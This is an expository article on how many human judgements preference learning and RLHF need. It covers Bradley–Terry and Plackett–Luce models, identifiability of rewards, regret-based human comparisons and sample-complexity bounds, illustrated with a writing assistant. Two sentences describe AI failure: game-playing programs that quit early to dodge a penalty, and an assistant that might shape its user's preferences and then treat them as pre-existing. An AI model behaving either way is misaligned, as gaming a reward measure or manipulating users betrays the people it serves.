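# When human preferences can be learned from few interactions

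## The problem of learning what a person wants from interaction

Preference learning is the part of machine learning concerned with inferring what people want from what they say, choose and do. It exists because a system that writes, recommends or drives on someone's behalf needs a measure of success, and designers often cannot write a good one down. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collect cases where designers' measures failed, including game-playing programs that quit early because quitting avoided a penalty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written measure with one fitted to human judgements, and developers of large language models rely on it heavily. Judgements take time and patience, so the number required matters. A few dozen are enough for some problems, while others cannot be solved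 with any number.

Suppose a writing assistant answers each request with either a short draft or a long one. The person prefers one length but has never said which. After reading a draft, the person clicks "like" with probability 0.6 if the length matches their preference and 0.4 if it does not. The assistant, or *learner*, sees only the person's clicks. The preference is *latent*, meaning that it affects the data but the learner never observes it. The two probabilities form a *human response model*, an assumed rule for how a person's preferences produce answers, reactions or actions.

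### Rewards, policies and states

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, and its standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function r(s, a) that scores action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and it may choose them at random. The value of a policy, V(π), is the average total reward it earns over an episode of H steps. For the writing assistant, the state is the request, the action is the choice of length, and the reward is how well the draft suits the person.

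In ordinary reinforcement learning the learner receives the reward after every step. In RLHF it does not. A person compares two *trajectories* (records of the states and actions in an episode), and the learner has to work backwards from the choice. Most of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the person prefers A to B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

The learner assumes that a person is equally likely to choose either of two options with equal rewards, and has a 73% chance of choosing the better one when the rewards differ by 1. It then picks the reward function under which the recorded choices were most probable, and looks for a policy that earns high reward under that function.

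The same model describes the clicks if we treat a "like" as preferring the draft to a neutral one with reward zero. A matching draft then has reward log 1.5, or about 0.41, and a mismatched draft has about −0.41. If shown drafts of both lengths side by side, this person would pick the matching one 69% of the time.

Sometimes the learner cannot see the state either. The model for that is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In the version of Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, a hidden state produces a noisy observation at each step, the learner acts, and the hidden state moves on. One observation is rarely enough to act well on, so a good policy has to use the history. The usual summary of that history is the *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. Zolnouri and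 Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, give the standard update, here with O(o | s′) for the probability of observation o in state s′:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum applies the transition rule P to the old belief. The factor in front then gives more weight to states that make the new observation more likely, and rescaling makes the probabilities add to one.

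If a person's taste never changes, the belief that they prefer short drafts is easy to update by hand. The odds start even. Each like on a short draft multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each short draft that gets no like divides them by 1.5. One like raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, and a second raises it to 0.69. If the second short draft gets no like, the probability returns to 0.5.

### What makes a click informative

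Suppose the person's taste is fixed and the learner must identify it with at most a 5% chance of error. It can count each like as a vote for the length shown and each missing like as a vote for the other length, then choose the majority. Each vote is right with probability 0.6, so the number of right votes out of n has mean 0.6n and standard deviation √(0.24n). The majority is wrong when this number falls below n/2, which is 0.1n below the mean. By the normal approximation, this happens 5% of the time when 0.1n equals 1.645 standard deviations, which gives n ≈ 65.

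Hoeffding's inequality, which involves no approximation, bounds the probability of error by exp(−2n × 0.1²), and meeting the target under this bound takes 150 clicks. The difference comes from slack in the inequality rather than anything about the person. Many guarantees in this field rest on similar inequalities, so their constants can overstate the number of interactions needed even where the scaling is right.

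The number of clicks needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from 0.5. The learner needs three clicks at 0.9 against 0.1, about 270 at 0.55 against 0.45, and about 6,800 at 0.51 against 0.49. At 0.5 against 0.5, no number is enough, because the clicks follow the same distribution whichever taste the person has, however strong it is. The taste is then not *identifiable* from clicks.

Fisher information measures how much one answer reveals about a hidden quantity. For a Bradley–Terry choice made with probability p, Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the Fisher information about the reward difference as p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. The general formula for a yes-or-no answer is (dp/dθ)² / (p(1 − p)), where θ is the hidden quantity. In the Bradley–Terry model, a small change in reward moves the choice probability most when the options are close.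 If a person clicks each option with probability 0.5 whatever their taste, a change of taste does not move the probability at all, so the click reveals nothing. How informative an answer is depends on how strongly its probability changes with the hidden quantity, relative to the noise, rather than on how hard the answer is to predict.

All of this assumes that the learner knows the response model. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that if the learner does not know the function linking rewards to choices, the best policy can be undetermined even with only two candidate functions.

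### Four things that can be hidden

A lasting preference for short drafts is a *fixed reward parameter*. This is the easiest case to learn, because every click gives evidence about the same unknown value and old clicks remain as informative as new ones.

The person may instead have an internal state that changes. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reader whose opinion of a text swings back and forth while reading. In its model, called a PORMDP, the learner sees the states of the world but not the internal state, which also affects the feedback. Older feedback may then no longer reflect what the person wants. Suppose the person's preference between short and long drafts flips with probability 0.1 before each new draft. A learner that updates its belief after each draft will never raise the probability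 that the person prefers short drafts above 0.83, even after an endless run of likes on short drafts.

Another case is the *type drawn anew for each person*. In *RL for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) study a learner that faces one of M possible MDPs, which is picked at random at the start of each episode, stays fixed until the end and is never revealed. Suppose every session brings a new reader, half of all readers prefer short drafts, and each reads three drafts and leaves. Pooled over readers, both lengths get likes exactly half the time, so the learner can find the two types only by noticing that clicks within a session are correlated. Even once it knows both types perfectly, a majority vote over three clicks misjudges the current reader 35% of the time, and more data from earlier sessions can't lower that error rate.

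The last candidate is the *state of the world*. Suppose a person wants short drafts on a phone and long ones at a desk, and the assistant cannot tell which device they are using. Their taste is stable, and the assistant might even know it. If a draft gets no like, the assistant could still be wrong about either the person's taste or the device.

The boundary between the person and the environment is partly a modelling choice. Zolnouri and Cayci include the user's goals, interpretations and mood in the environment's hidden state, which is observed through text and clicks. Kausik and colleagues treat the environment as observable and only the person's internal state as hidden. They also let that internal state depend on the whole history, whereas a POMDP requires Markov transitions.

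Theorists have mostly studied these unknowns in two separate literatures with nearly opposite assumptions.

| What may be hidden | Usual assumption in RLHF theory | Usual assumption in POMDP theory |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward parameter | Hidden; seen only through judgements | Known, or rewards visible |
| Changing internal state of the person | Absent | Can be part of the hidden state, if it follows Markov rules |
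| Type drawn for each person | Absent; one reward for everybody | Hidden in latent MDPs, with rewards visible |
| State of the world | Visible | Hidden |

Wang and colleagues' setting is typical of the RLHF column, since the learner sees every state and action but never the reward. Liu and colleagues' setting is typical of the other column, since the states are hidden and the reward is a known function of the observation. They defined the reward this way so that it would reveal nothing about the hidden state beyond what the observations already do. Their "weakly revealing" condition also rules out POMDPs with uninformative observations, the analogue of clicks at 0.5 against 0.5.

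A guarantee from one column therefore does not automatically carry over to the other. Kausik and colleagues explain why POMDP results do not cover their model even when the internal state follows Markov rules. In that case, the number of hidden states can exceed the number of observations by an exponential factor. The only guarantees they found for POMDPs with more hidden states than observations require visible rewards, but in their problem the reward depends on the hidden state.

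The hardest case is learning a reward that depends on states the learner never observes. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this as an open problem because people care about things like suffering or biodiversity, not streams of text. The agenda's questions are under what conditions the data could identify such a reward and how many samples that would take. Zolnouri and Cayci address part of this problem, with both the state and the reward hidden, but their guarantees cover only reward estimation, and they leave choosing a policy to later work.

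### Recovering the reward, finding a good policy, losing little

"Learning what the person wants" can mean at least three things, and they need different amounts of data.

The most ambitious goal is to recover the reward itself. Suppose the writing assistant has to estimate how strong the user's taste is. Estimating the probability of 0.6 to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,300 clicks, compared with the 65 needed to choose the right length.

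Choosing the right length is an example of finding a good policy. Theorists call a policy *ε-optimal* if its value is within ε of the best possible. A method's *sample complexity* is the number of episodes it needs to find such a policy with high probability, and its *query complexity* is the number of human judgements it needs to do so. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two because a program can often run another episode easily, while a judgement takes up somebody's attention.

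A learner can find a good policy from few interactions even when the preference is hard to detect. Suppose the person likes drafts of one length with probability 0.51 and drafts of the other with probability 0.49, and a draft's value is its chance of being liked. Finding out which length the person prefers takes those 6,800 clicks, but if an error of ε = 0.05 is acceptable, the learner needs none, because choosing the wrong length lowers a draft's value by only 0.02. However, a well-fitted reward doesn't guarantee a good policy. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the learner fits the reward to comparisons but then uses it to train a policy, and that this mismatch can lead to poor results. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever the fitted reward scores highest, which may be unlike anything the person has judged.

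The remaining goal is to lose little while learning. *Learning regret* adds up the shortfall over T episodes, where π* is the best policy and πₜ the one in use in episode t:

Regret(T) = Σₜ [V(π*) − V(πₜ)].

If the assistant alternates between short and long for its first 65 drafts, about half are the wrong length. Each of those loses 0.2 likes on average, or about 6.5 in total. In this example, the assistant could learn just as fast by showing whichever length the evidence so far favors, because a like on a short draft and a missing like on a long one are equally good evidence.

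If a person's opinion of one format doesn't help predict their opinion of another, an assistant can learn whether they like a format only by showing it to them, so learning their preferences can mean showing them formats they dislike. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, analysed this conflict for repeated choices among a fixed set of options. Trying every option equally often makes the expected loss from the final recommendation shrink exponentially with the number of rounds. A strategy whose regret during learning grows as slowly as possible, which is logarithmically, tries poor options so rarely that this loss shrinks only polynomially. They compare a trial on seriously ill patients, where every wrong treatment matters, with tests of a face cream, where only the quality of the product eventually sold matters.

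Kausik and colleagues make much the same distinction for systems that learn from people. Sample complexity is the right measure when developers train a policy against a reward model they have already fitted to human data, while regret is better when a deployed system learns from its own users' feedback, because those users receive the outputs it tries while learning. If users compare two drafts at a time, both drafts should count towards the regret, because the user has to read both.

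Low regret can also overstate how much a learner has learned if the learner controls what it works on. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) points out that a learner allowed to pick its own contexts can stay in one, find a good action there and keep its regret low. For example, an assistant that only took on thank-you notes would have low regret but know nothing about what the person wants in a report.

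Answering a learner's questions also takes human effort. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) treats this as a tradeoff between regret (the reward lost through poor choices) and query complexity (the number of questions asked), since a learner that seldom asks may keep making mistakes that one question would have prevented.

The conflict that Bubeck and colleagues proved between low regret and good final recommendations applies to long runs. In their analysis and simulations with small or moderate numbers of rounds, strategies built for low regret sometimes gave better final recommendations than equal sampling did. A learner with only a few interactions may therefore have less reason than one with many to set aside a separate phase for experiments.

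## Which preferences the data can identify

Even if the writing assistant could ask one person for unlimited comparisons, some facts about that person's reward would remain unknown. It makes sense to identify those facts before working out how many comparisons are needed.

Suppose a person choosing between drafts picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first draft's reward exceeds the second's by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of picking the first. The difference is about 1 for A over B and 2 for B over C. A's reward must then be about 3 higher than C's, so the person should pick A over C about 95% of the time. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit these figures, but so do 103, 102 and 100, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the differences unchanged.

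Suppose the person never makes a mistake and always picks A over B and B over C. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit these answers, but so do 3, 1 and 0, or any other numbers in the same order. The order alone is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. Say the assistant can either deliver B or use an unreliable tool that produces A or C with equal probability. The tool is worth 1.5 on average under both sets of rewards, while B is worth 2 under the first and 1 under the second, so the better choice depends on which set is correct.

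A person who sometimes errs can give the assistant more information than one who never does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove this for comparisons in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the gap in reward widens, so the assistant can infer the size of the gap from how often the person errs. They stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise. If the person picked the worse draft 10% of the time whatever the gap, the choices would reveal only the order. For drafts A, B and C, ranked in that order, an assistant that wrongly assumed the Bradley–Terry model would infer a gap of 2.2 between each pair. Under that model, the gap between A and C should be 4.4, the sum of the other two. The assistant could detect its error from this contradiction, but only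 because it had comparisons for all three pairs.

It matters less if the assistant has the right form of noise but doesn't know the amount. The assistant can then recover the differences in reward up to a common positive factor, and that factor doesn't change which policy is best.

### Rewards that fit the same data

Skalse and colleagues turn these observations into a general test. Two reward functions belong to the same *equivalence class* for a kind of data if no amount of that data could distinguish them. Uncertainty about which function in the class is correct is harmless for a task if they all lead to the same result in that task.

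The best-known source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Over a whole trajectory, the potential added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The return of every trajectory from s₀ shifts by this same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

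Suppose the assistant always writes an outline and then a draft. One reward function gives 5 points for the finished draft. Another gives 4 points for the outline and 1 for the draft. With γ = 1, adding a potential of 4 to the state "outline finished" turns the first function into the second. A person who compares only finished pieces of work would give the same answers under both, so the assistant can't learn whether they value outlines for their own sake. It doesn't need to know this, because every outline leads to a draft.

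Skalse and colleagues worked out what cannot be learned about a person's preferences from each of several kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. They assumed that the states are visible, the response model is correct, and the data come from one person who sees everything relevant.

| Unlimited data | What stays open about the reward | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
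| Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the same, plus the scale | Not always |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Shaping as above, the scale, and unreachable steps | Yes |
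| Demonstrations by a noisily rational person | Any shaping; how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes; unreachable steps | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a person who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the demonstrated actions optimal | Yes |

A fragment can be a single step or no steps at all. Comparing one step with no steps fixes the zero of the scale, so the data in the top row don't leave even an added constant undetermined. The "not always" is there because an order over outcomes doesn't determine how to choose between gambles, which was the problem with the unreliable tool. Lotteries avoid this problem because the person compares the gambles directly.

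### When the environment changes

The last column of the table holds only if the assistant acts in the environment where it learned. Suppose it learns by watching someone email drafts to a colleague, who reads half of them and ignores the rest. The sender's reward might be x for a draft the colleague reads and 2 − x for one the colleague ignores. Sending a draft is then worth 1 on average whatever x is, so the assistant can't learn x from the sender's behaviour. If a new colleague reads 90% of drafts, sending one is worth 0.2 + 0.8x on average. That is 1.8 if x = 2 and 0.2 if x = 0, and it could be any number if x can be any number.

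Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, then for any average reward, some reward function fits the demonstrations perfectly and gives the affected action that average. Comparing trajectories avoids this problem because trajectories show what happened, so the person can compare a draft that the colleague read with one that the colleague ignored. The result assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome.

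A simpler reward that depends only on the state and action still leaves ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all of it for one response model. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from demonstrations. In their model, the demonstrator chooses actions at random but favours those with higher long-run value, and a number λ sets how random the choices are. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, the rewards that fit are exactly

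f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where T gives the transition probabilities and v can be any function of the state. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add to one. The n missing numbers are the values v(s). Potential shaping in Ng's form is safe under new transition probabilities, because its potentials cancel along any trajectory. The formula for f has already averaged v over the old transition probabilities, so the cancellation fails when they change.

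A single choice reflects both immediate and later reward, which makes the two hard to separate. Suppose a person chooses between a short draft worth a and an outline worth b, which leads to a full draft worth c one step later. With λ = 1 and discount factor γ, the log-odds of choosing the outline are b − a + γc, and we can't determine both b − a and c from that one number. Choices from a second person with the same reward but a different discount factor can provide a second equation. If the log-odds are 0.5 for someone with γ = 0.5 and 0.9 for someone with γ = 0.9, then c = 1 and b = a.

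Cao and colleagues prove that two such demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if they differ in their discount factors or transition probabilities and the effect of these differences varies enough across actions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of reward shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same wrong reward in both.

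A learner with enough equations may still need a lot of data to solve them. Cao and colleagues warn that the solution is unstable when the environments are nearly identical. In the example, estimating c with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 5,700 observed choices from each person when the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9, but nearly 10 million when they are 0.89 and 0.90.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. As it approaches, fewer future rewards remain to influence each choice, so changes in a person's behaviour over time help separate present from future reward. Cao and colleagues show that this can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the final state's reward is known, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

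A learner that can choose the environments does much better. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate harmless ambiguity in how a reward is written, such as its scale, from ambiguity caused by watching behaviour in too few environments. For a reward on d states, their algorithm removes the second kind to within ε after watching behaviour in O(log(d/ε)) environments. Squaring the number of states therefore at most doubles the number of environments. This is the most encouraging count so far, but it assumes that the learner can put the person in any environment, which few real assistants can do.

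### Preferences and irrationality

All these results depend on a known response model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the case where the model is unknown. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. The learner sees only the behaviour.

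Someone who always picks short drafts may like short drafts and choose what they like, may prefer long drafts and reliably choose what they don't want, or may not care and pick short drafts out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever policy the learner then follows, there is a possible reward under which it would do at least half as badly as the worst policy could do under any reward.

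Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't rule out the perverse explanations, far-fetched as they seem, by preferring simple ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. Describing a person who wants the opposite of what they choose takes barely more code than describing one who wants what they choose, since it only adds a minus sign to both the reward and the planner. The explanation that ignores reward is among the shortest, because it amounts to a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of human biases takes more code. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, since program length depends on the programming language, and they concede that one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

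Watching the person in more environments doesn't solve this problem, because someone who reliably chose the opposite of what they wanted could do so in every environment. Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows in advance how demonstrators pursue their rewards, as do Amin and Singh.

To learn preferences, the learner has to assume something about the planner. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people are more likely to choose what they value more. Data can test parts of that assumption, as the comparisons of A, B and C did, but not its direction. A reversed model, in which people tend to choose the option with lower reward, fits every possible dataset exactly as well if the sign of every reward is also flipped. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and note that people must share some of them, because they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.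 Their result doesn't rule out preference learning, but it means the learner needs some knowledge of how people choose that doesn't come from watching them choose.

### People who judge by regret

One way to get such knowledge is to give people a reward function and see how they compare behaviour under it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) did this to test the usual assumption that people compare two clips of behaviour by the total reward in each.

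Suppose a van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, which is 5 steps away. In one clip it drives 2 steps towards the goal, and in another it drives 2 steps away. Both clips contain −2 points, so someone who adds up rewards would be indifferent. Knox and colleagues suspected that people would prefer the clip with better driving. They proposed that people instead compare clips by their *regret*, which measures how far each clip falls short of optimal behaviour. This is a property of the clip and should not be confused with learning regret. If V*(s) is the most reward obtainable from state s, and chance plays no part, then

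regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end)].

Driving towards the goal has regret −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and driving away has regret −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to negative regret, they pick the first clip 98% of the time. When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret in the full model includes the effects of bad decisions but excludes those of bad luck.

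Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind reveal the optimal policies. A clip's regret is never below zero, and it is zero only when every action in the clip is optimal. These clips therefore tie for the top of the person's ranking, and together they show every optimal action in every state. The proof uses only the order of the clips, so it holds even if the person never makes mistakes.

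Summed rewards can fail in three situations where regret succeeds. The first is when people choose without error. Consider a bet that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, against a safe option worth 0. Someone who adds up rewards ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, and does so even if the prize drops to 9, which makes the bet a bad one. Someone who judges by regret ranks both outcomes of the bet above safety when the prize is 11 and below it when the prize is 9.

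The second is a task whose length varies. Adding a constant was harmless for the three drafts, but adding 2 points to every step of the van's journey turns −1 per step into +1, so the best policy becomes never to arrive. Comparisons of equally long clips stay the same, because the constant cancels. Finally, if each clip is a single step, the discount factor can't be learned from comparing summed rewards. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications to language models use single-step clips.

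The regret model has these advantages, but it makes a stronger assumption about people, who must be able to recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, designed so that bad moves were obvious but the best moves often weren't. They recruited players online and taught them the rewards as sums of money, such as +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Each player then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

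Each model's score was its average cross-entropy loss on comparisons held out from fitting, where a lower loss means the model gave higher probability to the choices people made. Guessing at 50% scored 0.69, the summed-reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to giving a typical choice a probability of roughly 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model describes people better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

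With about 180 or more comparisons, the regret and summed-reward models both always led to near-optimal policies, but with about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data to help the summed-reward model, which without that part produced policies worse than acting at random. These results come from one small game without chance events, whose rewards the players had just learned, so they are better evidence against the summed-reward model than for regret as a general account of human judgement.

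### Fitting the person to the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's answers fit a chosen model instead of looking for a model that fits people better. They used the same kind of delivery game and checked whether the chosen model predicted these people's answers better than a control group's.

Displaying each clip's summed reward or regret made people's answers follow the corresponding model more closely, with 39 people in the summed-reward group, 43 in the regret group and 42 controls. That method isn't practical, because it requires knowing the reward that the learner is trying to find. Teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked, with 10 people per group. However, the learner did worse with answers from people trained to sum rewards than with answers from the controls.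 The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problems of summed reward, since answers can follow a model closely and still not determine a good policy.

Training transferred only partly to a new game with different rewards. People trained to sum rewards followed the sum-of-rewards model more closely in the new game, but regret training did not significantly change how well people followed the regret model. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. They also note that untrained people's answers were already close to the regret model. Learned policies improved after both kinds of training.

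The simplest intervention was to reword the question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly but significantly towards the summed-reward model. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" moved them towards the regret model, but not significantly. These groups had only 9 people each. In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither of two reworded questions had a significant effect on the model it targeted, and one moved answers significantly towards the other model.

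Wording is therefore part of the response model, but designers can't yet predict its effects reliably. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves, and they could use the reward they had assigned as a reference point. Outside the laboratory, an assistant that coached its own user would have no such reference point, and could create a preference and mistake it for one the user already had.

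### Choosing when several rewards remain possible

When a learner must act before the ambiguity is resolved, most methods pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead propose considering the *feasible set* of all rewards consistent with the feedback. The learner chooses the decision that minimizes the worst-case loss over this set. They call that minimum the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the task. It measures how much ambiguity can affect the result, whereas Skalse and colleagues' test determines only whether it can.

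In one simulated example, the learner estimates how much more a person, Alice, values one driving policy than another. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback leave every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible, so the robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be off by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the feasible set could be off by up to 1.64, twice as much. Because the range of possible values includes zero, the feedback doesn't settle which policy Alice prefers.

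For problems of this type, Lazzati and Metelli give an algorithm, Rob-ReL, whose loss is at most the uninformativeness plus ε. With S states, A actions and H steps, the number of recorded trajectories it needs per policy grows roughly as SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²), where ξ is the margin by which at least one reward satisfies all the feedback. Collecting more trajectories reduces ε but not the uninformativeness, which only more feedback can reduce. The algorithm assumes every comparison is correct, so a single mistaken answer can remove the true reward from the feasible set, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

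A decision may need little feedback, as in the example of the three drafts. Suppose A is worth 1, C is worth 0, and we know only from error-free comparisons that B is worth some b between them. Delivering B and using the unreliable tool could each lose up to 0.5 compared with the other. Choosing between them with a coin flip limits the worst-case average loss to 0.25. The assistant could instead ask whether the person would rather have B or an even chance of A or C. If they choose B, then b is between 0.5 and 1, and delivering B is optimal wherever b falls in that range.

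## How many comparisons are enough when the state is visible

Suppose the writing assistant has N recorded comparisons between drafts and can't ask for more. It sees every request and every draft, so only the reward is hidden. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses how well a learner can do with such data if the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a draft, such as its length or whether it opens with a summary. In a language model, the features usually come from the pre-trained network without its last layer. The learner has to estimate the d weights, which form a vector θ.

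### Fitting the weights

For comparison i, let zᵢ be the features of the draft the person chose minus the features of the draft they rejected. The difference in reward is θ · zᵢ, so the model gives the recorded choice probability σ(θ · zᵢ). Maximum likelihood selects the weights that minimise the loss

ℓ(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log σ(θ · zᵢ).

How precisely the answers determine θ depends on how sharply this loss curves around its minimum. If it is nearly flat in some direction, very different weights explain the answers almost equally well. The curvature is the matrix of second derivatives,

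(1/N) Σᵢ σ′(θ · zᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ, where σ′(u) = 1 / (2 + eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ).

The factor σ′ equals p(1 − p), the Fisher information in one choice, and it shrinks as the two rewards move apart. If no two drafts differ in reward by more than x, every such factor is at least

γ = 1 / (2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

The curvature is therefore at least γ times the *data covariance* Σ_D = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ, which depends only on the pairs the person compared, not on their answers.

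The error bound follows by comparing the loss at the fitted weights θ̂ with the loss at the true weights θ\*. Let E be the size of the error, in a sense defined below. Because of the curvature, the loss at θ̂ lies above its straight-line approximation from θ\* by at least an amount of order γE². But θ̂ minimises the loss, so the loss there can't exceed the loss at θ\*, and the straight line must fall by at least that amount. The slope of the line at θ\* comes entirely from noise in the person's answers. Over N independent answers this noise mostly averages out, leaving a slope of order √(d/N). So γE² is at most of order √(d/N) · E, and dividing by γE gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

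E ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N)),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. The error E is defined by

E² = (θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ Σ_D (θ̂ − θ\*) = (1/N) Σᵢ [(θ̂ − θ\*) · zᵢ]².

This is the average squared error in the predicted reward differences over the pairs the person compared. Bounding the error in all directions would require further assumptions. For example, if both drafts in every pair are equally formal, the weight on formality drops out of the loss, so it can't be identified from these comparisons.

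### What large reward differences cost

The number of comparisons in this bound is proportional to 1/γ², which is 16 if all drafts are equally good, about 91 if rewards differ by up to x = 2, and about 5 × 10⁸ if they differ by up to x = 10. Zhu and colleagues' proof uses x = 2LB, where feature vectors have length at most L and weight vectors have length at most B, although the lemma is printed with LB.

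For trajectories of H steps, the largest difference becomes 2HLB, so the exponent grows with H. Suppose each step can add at most 0.2 to the difference between two trajectories. Then x is 2 for trajectories of 10 steps and 10 for those of 50 steps. According to the bound, making the trajectories five times as long multiplies the number of comparisons by about five million.

One of the two factors of 1/γ comes from the proof, which treats the noise in every answer as if it were as large as possible. When rewards are far apart, the answers are predictable and the noise is small. Zhu and colleagues also derive the distribution of the estimate for large N, which accounts for this and implies that E² is at most about d/(γN) instead of d/(γ²N). With d = 10 features, reducing E to 0.1 then takes about 4,000 comparisons if the rewards of the two drafts in each pair are nearly equal, 9,500 if they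 always differ by 2, and 22 million if they always differ by 10.

The other factor is real for data like those in the last case. When rewards differ by 10, the mistakes that reveal the size of the gap occur only about once in 22,000 comparisons. But most pairs of long trajectories differ by less than the worst case. If each of 50 steps favours one trajectory or the other by 0.2, independently and with equal probability, the total difference is typically about 1.4, compared with 10 in the worst case.

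A large gap between two drafts is easy to notice even if it is hard to measure, and noticing it is enough to choose between them. The difficulty arises when a learner has to compare two good drafts by comparing each with a bad one. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 9 and C is worth 0. The person prefers A to C 99.995% of the time and B to C 99.988% of the time. Learning from these choices that A is better than B, with a 5% chance of error, takes roughly 75,000 comparisons of each draft with C. Comparing A with B directly takes about 10.

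Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, identify this as the source of the exponential factor in methods that collect comparisons while learning. Many of these methods pair each new response with one from a weak reference policy, which nearly always loses. They therefore regard the factor as a real limitation of those methods, but a learner that can choose its comparisons can make the dependence on the reward range polynomial.

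### Ranking several drafts at once

A person can rank K drafts instead of comparing two. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case. In this model, the person picks a favourite with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks from the remaining drafts in the same way until none are left.

A ranking replaces fewer separate comparisons than the number of pairs it orders, because the comparisons it implies are not independent. Ranking four drafts orders 6 pairs, and ranking nine orders 36. If the drafts are equally good, the Plackett–Luce formula implies that ranking four gives as much Fisher information as 3.8 separate comparisons of random pairs from the set, and ranking nine gives as much as 12.3.

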